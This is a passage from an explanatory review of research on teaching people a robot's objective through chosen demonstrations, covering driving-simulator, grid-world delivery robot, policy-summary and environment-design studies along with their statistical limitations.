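The path model with coverage had the highest average of the four groups in this final analysis, and was the only one to do significantly better than random scenes (p = 0.049). Huang and colleagues conclude that the path model and coverage are both useful, since neither was enough alone. They acknowledge that the result is significant only without a correction for multiple tests.

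The conclusion about the passenger model is weaker than it may appear, because the researchers report no direct comparison of the two coverage groups. One method's advantage over the random scenes was barely significant and the other's was not significant, but this does not show that the two methods differ from each other. A teacher who showed one scene of each kind might do about as well as one who used the path model.

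The overall effect of coverage is also uncertain. The paper calls it marginal and reports F(1,107) = 1.82 with a p-value of 0.07, but an F-value of 1.82 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. A p-value of 0.07 would be right if 1.82 were a t-value, so the statistic may be mislabelled. Huang's thesis repeats these figures. If the F-value is correct, the average benefit of coverage across the two methods is not even marginally significant.

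The size of the benefit is equally uncertain. With groups of fewer than 30 people, a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. The data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about twice that difference. The groups also took part at different times, so differences in who was recruited each time could have affected the comparison.

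### How far the results carry

All these results come from one objective in one simulator. A more defensive car's objective might be easier to teach to passengers, because the car would use fewer strategies, or harder, if its rare exceptions were the cases that mattered. The highway scenes contain only one other car and fall neatly into pairs of strategies, which the researchers defined by hand. Real traffic allows many more manoeuvres, and a lesson covering all of them could be very long. Huang suggests that a computer could find the strategies by grouping similar trajectories, but people might not group them the same way.

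Watching a short animation also differs from riding in a car. Passengers feel sudden braking, and because their safety is at stake, they have more reason to pay attention than crowd workers at home. Relying on simulation is a common limitation in this field. Qian and Unhelkar note that research on explaining robots through selected examples has mainly used simulated robots, and they tested such methods with physical ones.

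The tests provide weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the project's aim requires. The test scenes were new, but after a lesson with full coverage, people had already seen the car use the correct strategy in a similar scene. They could do well by remembering what the car had done, without any idea of how it weighs closeness against speed. Huang and her co-authors consider it possible that people learned the car's policy directly. A stricter test would use a new kind of situation that depends on the same trade-off, such as a junction where the car has to turn across oncoming traffic.

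In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues also analyse what happens when the teacher's model of the learner is wrong, and Huang's thesis gives the details. In the first test, simulated passengers ignore one of the car's five features, either changes of speed or turning, and teaching works much less well. In half of the scenes chosen as examples, the car's trajectory was not the best one under the objective that such a passenger should have inferred.

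A missing feature affects the exact learner most, because she permanently eliminates the correct trade-offs as soon as one trajectory fails to match them perfectly. The examples chosen for the learner who eliminates by path worked slightly better than the rest. When the simulated passengers ignored changes of speed, the methods ranked much as they had in the experiment with people. Huang suggests that the real participants may also have overlooked acceleration, which is hard to judge in a video. The similar ranking is only a hint of this, since nobody asked the participants what they had noticed.

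Passengers who considered a feature that wasn't in the car's objective learned as well as those who considered only the features that were. This result depends on a lenient standard, which counted any belief as correct if it had the right trade-offs among the features in the objective. A passenger who wrongly thought that the objective included smooth turning would have passed, although she might mispredict the car's behaviour on a winding road.

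The second test changed the learners' tolerance, τ or β, by a factor of two. Simulated passengers who were more cautious about rejecting candidates learned almost nothing from any of the sequences. Those who were less cautious learned well from most of the sequences chosen for approximate learners, but not from random scenes or the exact model's single example. The researchers had set the tolerance by a rule of thumb, so real people could well differ from the model by this much. Losey and O'Malley (2019) point out in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot can teach optimally only if it knows how the person learns. They describe other methods that use people's feedback to correct a wrong assumption about how they learn. The car in the driving study chose all its examples in advance and never checked what its passengers had understood.

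The fixed list of 1,000 candidates is another simplification. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) criticises this type of learner model for only updating the relative probabilities of a static set of beliefs. Such a model cannot represent a passenger who thinks of the right explanation only halfway through the lesson.

The journal version also proposes a model of a learner who combines inference about the objective with memories of similar scenes. The model's predictions correlated with people's confidence ratings at up to r = 0.61, compared with at most 0.40 for the approximate models. The researchers designed this model after seeing the coverage effect and tested it on the same ratings, so it also needs testing on new data.

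No replication of the driving study appears to have been published. The coverage idea predates the 2017 paper. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an earlier workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, recommends combining a model of noisy inference with coverage of the possible strategies. The abstract is not independent support, because it comes from the same project.

In a later study, *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that people understood a robot's policy more quickly if they saw it in critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. When the robot was going to face environments unlike those it had trained in, showing people states it would not normally visit was more effective. Both findings support choosing which scenes to show people rather than waiting for them to occur, but neither tests the path model or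 the coverage rule. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, still describes the best way to teach people a robot's policy as an open question, and notes that people's understanding of complicated policies seems to stop improving even after several kinds of help.

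## A delivery robot among patches of mud

After the driving study, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to choose each example according to what the learner would expect the robot to do at that point. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the idea with a robot that delivers packages in a grid world where some cells contain mud.

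The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for each patch of mud it crosses. The learner knows that steps and mud are both penalised, but she does not know m, the number of steps that carry the same penalty as one patch. She sees the robot take two extra steps to go round a patch, so m ≥ 2, because otherwise it would have crossed. She then sees it cross a patch that it could have avoided with four extra steps, so m ≤ 4. Another single patch cannot narrow this range, because any two routes between the same cells of a grid differ by an even number of steps, so no detour takes exactly three extra steps.

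Lee and colleagues illustrate the crossing with a grid that contains two mud patches. Their weights match this grid only if the direct route crosses just one patch. Crossing both would carry a penalty of 6, so the robot would prefer the four-step detour.

### What the learner expected

Suppose one learner thinks that mud costs 10 steps and another thinks that it costs 2.5. Both watch the robot cross the patch. The learner who thought 10 expected a detour, so she has to lower her estimate to 4 or less. The learner who thought 2.5 expected the robot to cross, so she sees nothing to revise. A perfect reasoner with the same best guess would still note the upper limit of 4. Lee and colleagues in effect assume that people do not, because people compare the robot's route with the one they had in mind. The inequality from section one then applies only to that route:

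v · (Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ_w)) ≥ 0.

Here ξ is the robot's run, ξ_w is the run that would be best under the weights w the learner has in mind, and v is any weights she might consider next. If the two runs are the same, the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and rules out no weights. If they differ, ξ_w is a *counterfactual trajectory*, a run the robot could have made but did not.

Standard IRL instead uses the one-action alternatives from section one, in which the robot departs from its usual policy once and then returns to it. This can miss the alternative that a person would think of. In an invented example, the only way round a patch of mud takes six extra steps, and the robot crosses the patch. Standard IRL considers what the robot would do after first stepping aside. Continuing round the mud would then add a penalty of 5 for the remaining extra steps, while stepping back and crossing would add 1 for the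 step and 3 for the mud, so the robot would step back. The alternative is therefore the original route with two wasted steps, and comparing the two shows only that steps are penalised. A learner who thought that the mud penalty m was 10 would have expected the robot to take the whole detour, and would learn from the crossing that m ≤ 6.

Standard IRL can also treat a demonstration as more informative than it is, because it considers every action in every state, while people think of only a few alternatives. Some of the alternatives IRL considers make no sense under any objective, such as going round mud early in the route and then crossing mud later.

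### An earlier attempt to order the examples

The group's earlier paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), studied a teacher that ignores expectations. It measured how informative a demonstration is by the size of the set of weight vectors consistent with it. Every weight vector was scaled to length 1, so a vector of three weights is a point on the surface of a sphere, and a more informative demonstration leaves a smaller area of that surface.

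In the first experiment, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three grid worlds and then drew the robot's route in new layouts. People drew 61% of the routes correctly after seeing the most informative demonstrations, which the set-cover method had picked, compared with 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, but a perfect reasoner would have done best with the most informative set. People also rated the set-cover method's demonstrations as the least informative of the three sets.

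The second experiment tested *scaffolding*, which means supporting learners with structure, for example by starting with easy material. Another 108 people saw five demonstrations per grid world. One group saw them in order from least to most informative, another saw the same ones in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative ones. The order made almost no difference. On the hardest tests, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who started with easy ones.

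Simple pictures helped more clearly. People answered 45% of the hardest tests correctly when the demonstrations contained few irrelevant patches and each resembled the one before, compared with 31% when the pictures were cluttered and dissimilar. However, they also reported more effort and puzzlement with the simple pictures. They could not watch earlier demonstrations again, and some thought they had seen the robot behave in two different ways in the same layout.

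Lee and colleagues concluded that area alone is a poor measure of what a person learns. Their method gave a demonstration the same value the second time a learner saw it as the first.

### The selection algorithm

The 2022 method replaces the fixed value with one that depends on a model of the learner's beliefs. It works as follows:

1. Represent the learner's beliefs as a region of possible weights. In the experiment, the teacher assumed at first only that she knew steps were costly.
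2. Draw a sample of weights from this region.
3. For every available demonstration and every sampled set of weights, compute the run that a learner with those weights would expect. Compare it with the robot's actual run to get an inequality.
4. For each demonstration, apply all its inequalities to the region and measure the area that remains.
5. Show the demonstration with the highest ratio of the area before to the area after. Shrink the region accordingly and go back to step 2, until the best available ratio is 1.

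Suppose the learner has seen the two-step detour, and the model allows m to be anywhere between 2 and 10. To keep the example simple, the length of this range replaces the area, and the sampled beliefs are 3, 5 and 9. Another two-step detour would surprise none of the learners with these beliefs, so its ratio is 1. If the robot crosses where a detour would take six steps, it surprises only the learner who believes 9. The range shrinks to half its length, from 2 to 6, so the ratio is 2. If it crosses where a detour would take four steps, it surprises the learners who believe 5 and 9. The range shrinks to a quarter of its length, from 2 to 4, so the ratio is 4. The algorithm shows this crossing next because it has the highest ratio.

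In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) prefers the ratio to the difference in area because the difference is a poor guide when the region is long and thin, as volume was for the maze observer. Within a single round, both measures lead to the same choice of demonstration because the area beforehand is the same for every candidate. The choice of measure matters only for comparing gains across rounds or deciding when they have become too small.

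*Feature scaffolding* also limits how many features the learner has to think about at once. The robot's objective also assigns 3.5 to recharging its battery. The teacher first shows only demonstrations that reveal how mud compares with steps, then how recharging compares with steps, and finally demonstrations that involve all three. In that last stage, for example, the robot will cross mud to recharge if this takes no extra steps, since 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, but not if it takes two. The teacher cannot introduce features one at a time, because behaviour reveals only how one weight compares with another. Each stage continues until no permitted demonstration would give the learner new information.

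The same model of beliefs also measures how hard a test is. A test is easy if most of the weights the learner considers possible would lead her to the right route. If she spreads her belief evenly between 2 and 10, a test with a two-step detour is easy, because every value in the range predicts the detour. A test with a four-step detour is hard, because only values up to 4, a quarter of the range, predict that the robot will cross. The 2021 measure counted all the weights that lead to the right route, whether or not the learner considered them possible.

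### Surprising examples and easy tests

Lee and colleagues tested both ideas on 216 people in three grid worlds. The first had the delivery robot. In the second, a robot received different penalties for two kinds of tile. In the third, a robot could reduce the penalty for each step by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and the other objects, so people could not rely on what they already knew about mud. They knew which features the robot's objective included, but not their weights.

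The researchers selected demonstrations either by the learner's likely beliefs or by the older method with one-action deviations, each with or without feature scaffolding. This gave four groups of 54 people. Every group saw the same number of demonstrations, five or seven per grid world, and each set left the same area of possible weights, so a perfect reasoner would have learned the same amount in every group. Afterwards, people drew the robot's route in six new layouts per grid world, and only optimal routes counted as correct.

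The difficulty measure predicted people's accuracy well. After the researchers excluded four outliers, people answered 86% of the easy tests correctly, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. But the researchers computed difficulty by assuming that everyone had learned which features the robot sought and which it avoided, so the result does not show that the measure can track one person's beliefs.

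Selection by beliefs made no significant difference overall. It raised the score on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered the score on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). People who saw these demonstrations also reported more mental effort and replayed them slightly more often. Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on average, but the scores of the four groups are more revealing:

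| Method of selection | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action deviations, all features at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action deviations, feature scaffolding | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Learner's beliefs, all features at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Learner's beliefs, feature scaffolding | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The drop on easy tests came entirely from people who saw surprising demonstrations about all the features at once. People who saw surprising demonstrations with feature scaffolding did as well on easy tests as any other group and had the highest average on hard ones, though that lead was not significant. They also rated the effort higher than any other group did. Feature scaffolding may therefore help when the demonstrations are surprising, although its average effect does not show this.

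Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. The algorithm always picks the demonstration that could teach the most, even if the learner cannot take it in. Limiting the features may have slowed the algorithm enough for learners to keep up. Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, concludes that a demonstration should differ from the learner's expectation "just enough" to be informative. If the difference is too small, she learns nothing, and if it is large, she may not be able to make sense of it in a single step.

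The worst group's sequence was also partly an artefact of the study's design. The algorithm would otherwise have finished teaching that group in fewer demonstrations than the other groups, so the researchers equalised the numbers by choosing demonstrations with 70% of the maximum gain in two of the three grid worlds. They also point out that three features may be too few for feature scaffolding to help much.

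### Checking what the learner has understood

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, the group added tests during the lesson and used the answers to update its model of the learner.

This required a model that could restore beliefs it had ruled out. Suppose the teacher has shown that m ≥ 2 and removed all lower values from the region of the learner's beliefs. If the learner then answers a test as if m were 1, no belief in the region can explain her answer. The new model is a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible beliefs, each with a score for how likely the learner is to hold it. After a demonstration, beliefs that fit it gain relative to the rest, whose scores fall exponentially with their distance from fitting. A wrong answer raises the scores of beliefs that would explain it. The program also redraws the collection as it goes, to concentrate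 it on likely beliefs, and resets it if an answer contradicts nearly every belief in it.

Each lesson covers a few related inequalities, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. The learner watches the demonstrations and then takes a test in a different-looking layout with distracting clutter. If she draws the wrong route, she sees the right one beside her own. She then watches a simpler demonstration of whatever her answer suggests she missed and takes a new test. If she fails again, she gets only tests and corrections until she answers correctly. The group based this last stage on the *testing effect*, the finding that people often learn more if they spend part of their study time on tests.

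The experiment used the delivery and skateboard worlds and compared three kinds of lesson. One group of 68 people saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and a third had the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts per world. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a predicted route earns than the robot's own.

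Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full loop. The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, a significant difference (p = 0.027). Tests and answers did not differ significantly from either of the other conditions, so the experiment cannot show how much the full loop's extra demonstrations and repeated tests contributed.

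Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard world. In the delivery world, the researchers' scaling makes one step worth about 0.21. People who saw only demonstrations lost almost exactly one step per test there, the same as if they had crossed the mud every time when a two-step detour was better. With the full loop, people lost about three quarters of a step.

The tests also showed how often a lesson fails. Of the 70 people who originally took the full loop, only one passed every diagnostic test at the first attempt. That person received no remedial teaching, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Narayan, who examined wrong answers from the group's earlier data, gives an example in which most people who failed a test had missed the first lesson about mud and treated it as a smaller penalty than two steps.

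Even the full loop did not reliably teach people the weights. At the end, the researchers asked participants to guess the weights and checked only whether the signs were right. Mud, for instance, had to be a penalty. In the delivery world, 40 of the 68 people who had taken the full loop passed this check, compared with 34 of the 66 who had seen only demonstrations. Lee found this result surprising and took it as a sign that people probably do not perform IRL the way the algorithm models it.

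### Stating the weights

Lee and colleagues argue that even if a robot states its weights, people may find it hard to work out the best behaviour from the numbers, especially if there are many features or a feature is as vague as aggressiveness. They cite *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) as evidence that people understand a robot better if demonstrations accompany the numbers. In that study, a delivery robot had to balance travel time, the risk of collisions and intrusiveness. The researchers gave each participant a made-up set of priorities and asked whether the robot's plan was the best available under them.

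Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah reached a different conclusion in 2022. Lee reports that they compared stated weights with demonstrations from states where the best and worst actions differed most in value, and that stated weights did better on both objective and subjective measures. The result may depend partly on how researchers measure understanding. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), for example, participants ranked the features by importance after hearing an explanation. Someone who has just read that mud carries a penalty of 3 and a step a penalty of 1 can rank them correctly and still predict the wrong route.

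Lee ran a further experiment that tested predictions. One group saw the weights as a bar chart with exact figures, which stayed on the screen during the tests. The others had the full loop, either alone or together with the weights. There were again 68 people in each group. The table shows their regret alongside that of the two groups from the closed-loop experiment:

| Average regret | Delivery | Skateboard |
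|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Demonstrations, tests and answers | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Full loop and weights | 0.12 | 0.32 |

People who had only the weights made the worst predictions, and the gap was largest in the skateboard world, where they had to plan the whole route before they could use the weights. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step it walks and 0.5 for each step it rides, and the goal is 10 steps away, so it loses 10 points by walking straight there. If the skateboard is 3 steps away and 9 steps from the goal, the robot loses only 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 points by fetching it and riding. If the skateboard is 6 steps away and 10 steps from the goal, the robot would lose 6 + 5 = 11 points that way, so it should walk. A person who knows both weights can easily misjudge such cases by eye.

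Yet people given only the weights rated their understanding of the robot at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for those given the full loop alone, and found the teaching less frustrating and confusing. Adding the weights to the full loop raised its rating to 4.19 but did not significantly improve predictions. Lee warns that people who feel this confident may stop learning too early. This is a problem for any method that lets learners decide what they need, although Qian and Unhelkar found that people did better when they could request examples as well as see those the program chose.

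The comparison favours the full loop because people in that group practised drawing routes and saw their mistakes, while people given only the weights read a page and went straight to the final tests. A group that practised with the weights but saw no demonstrations would show how much of the gap was due to practice. The full-loop group's averages are identical in the two experiments, which suggests that Lee reused the data from the first. If so, he did not assign people to all three groups at random at the same time.

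These differences may explain why the result conflicts with Sanneman and Shah's. Sanneman and Shah gave demonstrations without lessons or tests, and they used different tasks. Lee thinks that the best method depends on the domain, and that stated weights become less adequate as domains become more complex. A pilot study by Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offers evidence in the same direction, though it is weak because the study had only 12 participants in four groups. People cleared a table with a simulated robot, and those who had seen easy demonstrations did better than those given a sheet of reward values.

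### Stating the plan

A robot could also describe what it is about to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, studied the order in which it should mention the steps. In their scenario, a worker meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks for its plan. The robot intends to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors.

If the robot describes its plan from the beginning, it first says that it will go to the central corridor, which fits almost any plan. Persiani and Hellström's method picks the steps that are likely under the true plan and unlikely under the others the worker might be considering, so the robot begins by naming the objects it will collect and the door it will use. This applies the principle behind belief-based demonstrations to sentences.

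Ten participants worked through 12 such scenarios and guessed the robot's goal from three options after each sentence. With the informative order, 85% of their guesses were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. They needed to hear about half of the plan to do as well when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot started from the beginning. The informative order led to correct answers significantly earlier than either alternative (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014).

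The method assumes that the worker already knows how the robot plans, and the participants had a thorough introduction to its task. They had to identify a goal in a single situation and did not have to learn how the robot makes trade-offs. If a delivery robot announces that it will cross the mud, its owner knows what it will do on that route but still cannot predict whether it will cross when the detour is two steps shorter.

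## How people reason when they predict a robot

The lessons about the car and the delivery robot all depended on a guess about how people learn. For most of the lessons, the guess was that people infer the robot's objective from its behaviour and then plan with that objective to predict what it will do next, the two steps Lee and colleagues describe. But people could also expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar scene they have seen, without inferring its objective.

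Research on how people learn from each other makes the same distinction. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* calls repeating what others did *choice imitation* and inferring what they want *goal emulation*, and reports two brain-imaging studies of how people settle on one or the other. In the driving study, the passengers who had only seen the car merge in front expected it to do so everywhere, and they may well have been imitating.

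### Lessons for copying and lessons for inference

The difference matters to a teacher. Suppose a car's objective makes one unit of closeness as bad as 3 seconds of delay. The teacher shows the car merging behind when this delays it by 2.8 seconds, and merging in front when merging behind would delay it by 3.2 seconds. A learner who infers objectives now knows the trade-off almost exactly. When the car later gets stuck behind a lorry, and passing would save 5 seconds but add one unit of closeness, she correctly predicts that it will pass. A learner who copies has to guess, because he has never seen the car behind a lorry.

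Suppose instead that the teacher shows the car merging behind, which delays it by 1 second, and passing a lorry to save 8 seconds. The copier can predict that the car will also pass to save 5 seconds. The learner who infers objectives can't be sure it will, because she knows only that one unit of closeness is as bad as somewhere between 1 and 8 seconds of delay. But the copier will also wrongly expect the car to pass when that would save only 2 seconds.

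*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of learner in simulations and then with people. It studied *policy summaries*, small sets of examples meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. The inferring learner was a program that used a form of IRL for noisy agents, then planned using the inferred reward. The copying learner did not use reward and predicted the action in an unfamiliar state from what the agent had done in the most similar states.

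The researchers chose examples for the inferring program with Brown and Niekum's set-cover method. For the copying program, they repeatedly added the example that would leave it with the fewest wrong predictions. They tested the programs on a grid of tiles in five colours, each with its own reward, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment, in which an agent uses six blood measurements to decide which of two drugs to give, if any. With few exceptions, each program predicted best from the examples chosen for its own way of learning.

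Then 147 people each saw one of the two sets of examples, for either the grid or the HIV simulator, and predicted nine further actions. The table shows the share of correct predictions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV simulator and 20% in the grid.

| Domain and examples | Copying program | Inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, chosen for copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
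| HIV, chosen for inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, chosen for copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, chosen for inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The contrast between the programs arises partly because Lage and colleagues picked examples and test questions that would produce it, so the results for people are more informative. In the HIV simulator, people got about one more question in nine right with the examples chosen for copying (p < 0.001). This fits their accounts of their method, since 78% described matching the new charts to the examples and only one person described working out what a treatment was for.

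The HIV task gave people little chance to do anything else. The researchers had disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements, and one participant wrote that they were unsure whether each bar in the chart was good or bad. The researchers had also picked this domain because they expected people to have trouble understanding how the drugs changed the measurements, and people need to know that to plan from an objective.

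In the grid, the choice of examples made no difference. About 27% of people described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inference got 66% of the predictions right, and those who described copying got 27%. But nearly everyone in the inference group wrote that the agent was heading for blue tiles or for a place to stop, often by the shortest route. Only one mentioned ranking the colours. They had recognised the agent's main goal, which is easier than working out how it would trade one colour against another.

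### Showing the choices that matter most

A teacher can also choose examples without any model of the learner, by showing the states in which the robot's choice matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the expected totals of the best and the worst action. Their algorithm runs the agent many times and keeps short clips around the most important states. It would leave out a stretch of uninterrupted highway, which Amir and Amir use as an example of a summary that conveys very little.

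They tested the clips on 40 people, who watched pairs of Pac-Man agents that differed only in how long they had trained, and chose one to play on their behalf. People picked the better agent more often after watching the important moments than after watching random moments or the start of a game. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses the method as the baseline for a user study.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a similar idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state *critical* if the best action there is much better than the average one. They trained two driving policies, one for longer than the other, and asked 60 people in which situations they would take control from the car. People who had seen ten critical states for each policy were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse one (p = 0.001). People who had seen a one-minute drive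 or random states did not make this distinction.

Both experiments asked people to judge an agent's competence, and neither tested whether they understood its trade-offs. There is reason to expect importance to be a poor guide to trade-offs. In the lorry example, the teacher narrowed down the trade-off with two merges in which the choice between going in front and going behind was nearly a tie. When merging behind would delay the car by 3.2 seconds, merging in front is better by the equivalent of only 0.2 seconds. When the delay would be 10 seconds, merging in front is better by 7. A teacher who looks for the largest gap between the best and second-best actions, as some later versions of the method do, will show the 10-second case. From that case, a learner can infer only that one unit of closeness is no worse than 10 seconds of delay.

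The original formula, which uses the worst action, has a different problem. If the car could also crash, at a penalty equivalent to 100 seconds, the gap between the best and worst actions would be 97 in both cases. The crash penalty dominates the measure, so the clips will mostly show the car avoiding a crash, which both an aggressive car and a defensive one would do. Similarly, Amitai and Amir (2021) argue in *I Don't Think So* that the same states may be important for two good agents, and the agents may act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if they act differently in many other states.

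Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether seeing important states helps people infer an agent's priorities. They trained agents with different rewards and asked people which of two things each agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. People who saw important states did no better than people who saw random ones when judging simulated cars, but they did better when judging Pac-Man agents (p = 0.002).

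Bar charts that split the value of an action into its sources, such as speed and lane position, helped in both domains. Such charts come close to telling people the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have suited the task too well. The participants might still have struggled to predict what the agent would do, like the people who read a robot's weights in Lee's experiment.

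Amitai and Amir's method runs two agents side by side and shows people the states in which they choose different actions. In the game Frogger, this helped people identify the more skilful agent in all three comparisons. With simulated cars trained on different rewards, it helped significantly in one of two comparisons, mostly because the important states for one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The method also needs a second agent, so a passenger with one car would need someone to train another with different trade-offs for comparison.

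Selection by IRL has the opposite weakness. It favours near-ties because they constrain the weights most tightly, but a passenger who mispredicts one is wrong about a choice that hardly affects the car's score. It also assumes that the robot pursues its objective well. If a badly trained car fails to brake for pedestrians, a method that treats every action as optimal will search for weights that make this optimal, whereas a critical state shows the failure.

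### Correcting a robot's mistakes

All these methods show people what the robot does. Narayan (thesis, May 2025; online August 2026) also tried showing them what it would *not* do. The idea comes from mathematics teaching. Many pupils think that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. In one study, pupils who explained and corrected wrong answers like this did better on a later test than pupils who only solved problems.

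Narayan taught 39 people about Lee and colleagues' delivery robot, which the thesis calls a taxi, and their skateboard robot, with the same curriculum. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and faced the same layouts in the tests between them. Only the format of these tests differed:

- 14 people predicted the robot's route.
- 13 people predicted the route and explained their reasoning.
- 12 people saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right one and explained that.

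The wrong routes were mistakes that many people had made in the group's earlier experiments. Everyone got the same feedback on wrong answers as in Lee's lessons. The lesson ended with a final test, and 30 of the 39 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

Narayan expected the people who corrected wrong routes to do best and those who only predicted to do worst, both in the number of correct routes and in regret. Narayan also expected this order in how well people retained what they had learned, by both measures, and in how much they felt the tests had improved their understanding. The sixth hypothesis was that correcting wrong routes would be the most taxing. The data supported none of the six. For example, the p-value for the number of correct routes was 0.53 on the immediate test and 0.87 on the delayed test.

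As expected, people who had only predicted routes got fewer right on average a day later, while both other groups got more right. Narayan's abstract presents this as a sign that explanations and wrong examples improve retention, but the groups' changes in correct routes (p = 0.59) and regret (p = 0.23) did not differ significantly. Five of the 13 people in the explanation group also failed to return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so those who did return may have been unusually motivated.

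The experiment does not show that wrong examples are useless either. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have done little of the thinking the method is meant to prompt.

### What the explanations reveal

Two people sorted the participants' 363 written explanations into five types. Some explanations referred to the costs and trade-offs of features, which Narayan calls IRL-like reasoning. For example, one participant decided against a recharging station because the detour made it "not worth it". Others referred to what the robot had done in a demonstration, restated the task, or only expressed confidence or confusion. The fifth type covered everything else.

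The two people agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations they both sorted. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories are usable but not clear-cut.

Narayan then classified each of the 25 people who had written explanations by the type of explanation they used most often. Fifteen mainly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, four restated the task, three wrote about their confidence or confusion, two copied, and one fell into the remaining category. On both final tests, the 15 who mainly reasoned about costs and trade-offs had more correct routes and lower regret than the other groups, except for the one person in the remaining category, who did about as well or better.

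Narayan concludes that people naturally reason this way about robots, and that doing so helps them. The second claim is hard to assess because the comparison between inference and copying includes only two people who copied, and Narayan reports no significance test for it. The direction of cause is also unclear. Someone who has worked out that mud is worse than two steps can write about how bad mud is, while someone who hasn't can only restate the task or say they are confused. Good explanations may therefore result from learning the objective rather than help people learn it. The same uncertainty applies to the people who noticed that the agent favoured blue tiles in Lage and colleagues' grid.

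The task may also have encouraged people to think about costs. Each part of the lesson dealt with one trade-off, and the most natural way to explain why a route is wrong is to say that its cost is too high. The 14 people who only predicted routes wrote no explanations, so nobody knows how they reasoned. In the HIV simulator, where people did not know what the measurements meant, nearly everyone who described a method had copied. Together, the two studies suggest that people use whichever method the task makes easier.

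People can reason about trade-offs without estimating the weights correctly. Many of Lee's participants got even the signs of the weights wrong after the full loop. A person may decide that a detour is "not worth it" without any stable idea of how many extra steps would be worth taking.

A better test would use people's predictions instead of their descriptions, in scenes that look like a demonstration but where the correct prediction is the opposite. For example, people who had seen the car pass a lorry to save 8 seconds could be asked what it would do if passing another lorry saved only 2. People who copied the demonstration would expect the car to pass again, while those who had learned the trade-off from the two close merges would correctly expect it to stay behind.

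## Robots that choose the scenes from which they learn

A robot that has to learn what a person wants is in the same position as the passenger. Suppose a self-driving car should merge the way its owner would. Her driving on an empty road would not show how much delay she would accept to stay clear of other cars. The car can wait for her to meet traffic, or it can put her in a simulator and choose the traffic. Amin and Singh's greedy observer chose mazes for an agent that never made mistakes. People make mistakes and have limited time, so later methods are designed to get as much information as possible from a few noisy demonstrations or answers.

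### Where the current estimate would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot choose the environment in which its current estimate could cost the most. The robot gives every candidate reward function R a probability P(R). If it follows a policy π in environment T, and R is what the person wants, it loses the difference between the best possible total, V*(R, T), and the total that π achieves, V_π(R, T). The average of this loss over all the candidates is the *Bayesian regret*:

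BR(T, π) = Σ P(R) · [V*(R, T) − V_π(R, T)].

The robot then picks the environment that solves

max over T of (min over π of BR(T, π)).

For each available environment, the robot finds the policy with the lowest expected loss under its current beliefs. It then picks the environment where that loss is highest. The person demonstrates the task there, the robot updates its probabilities with the Boltzmann-rational model, and the cycle repeats.

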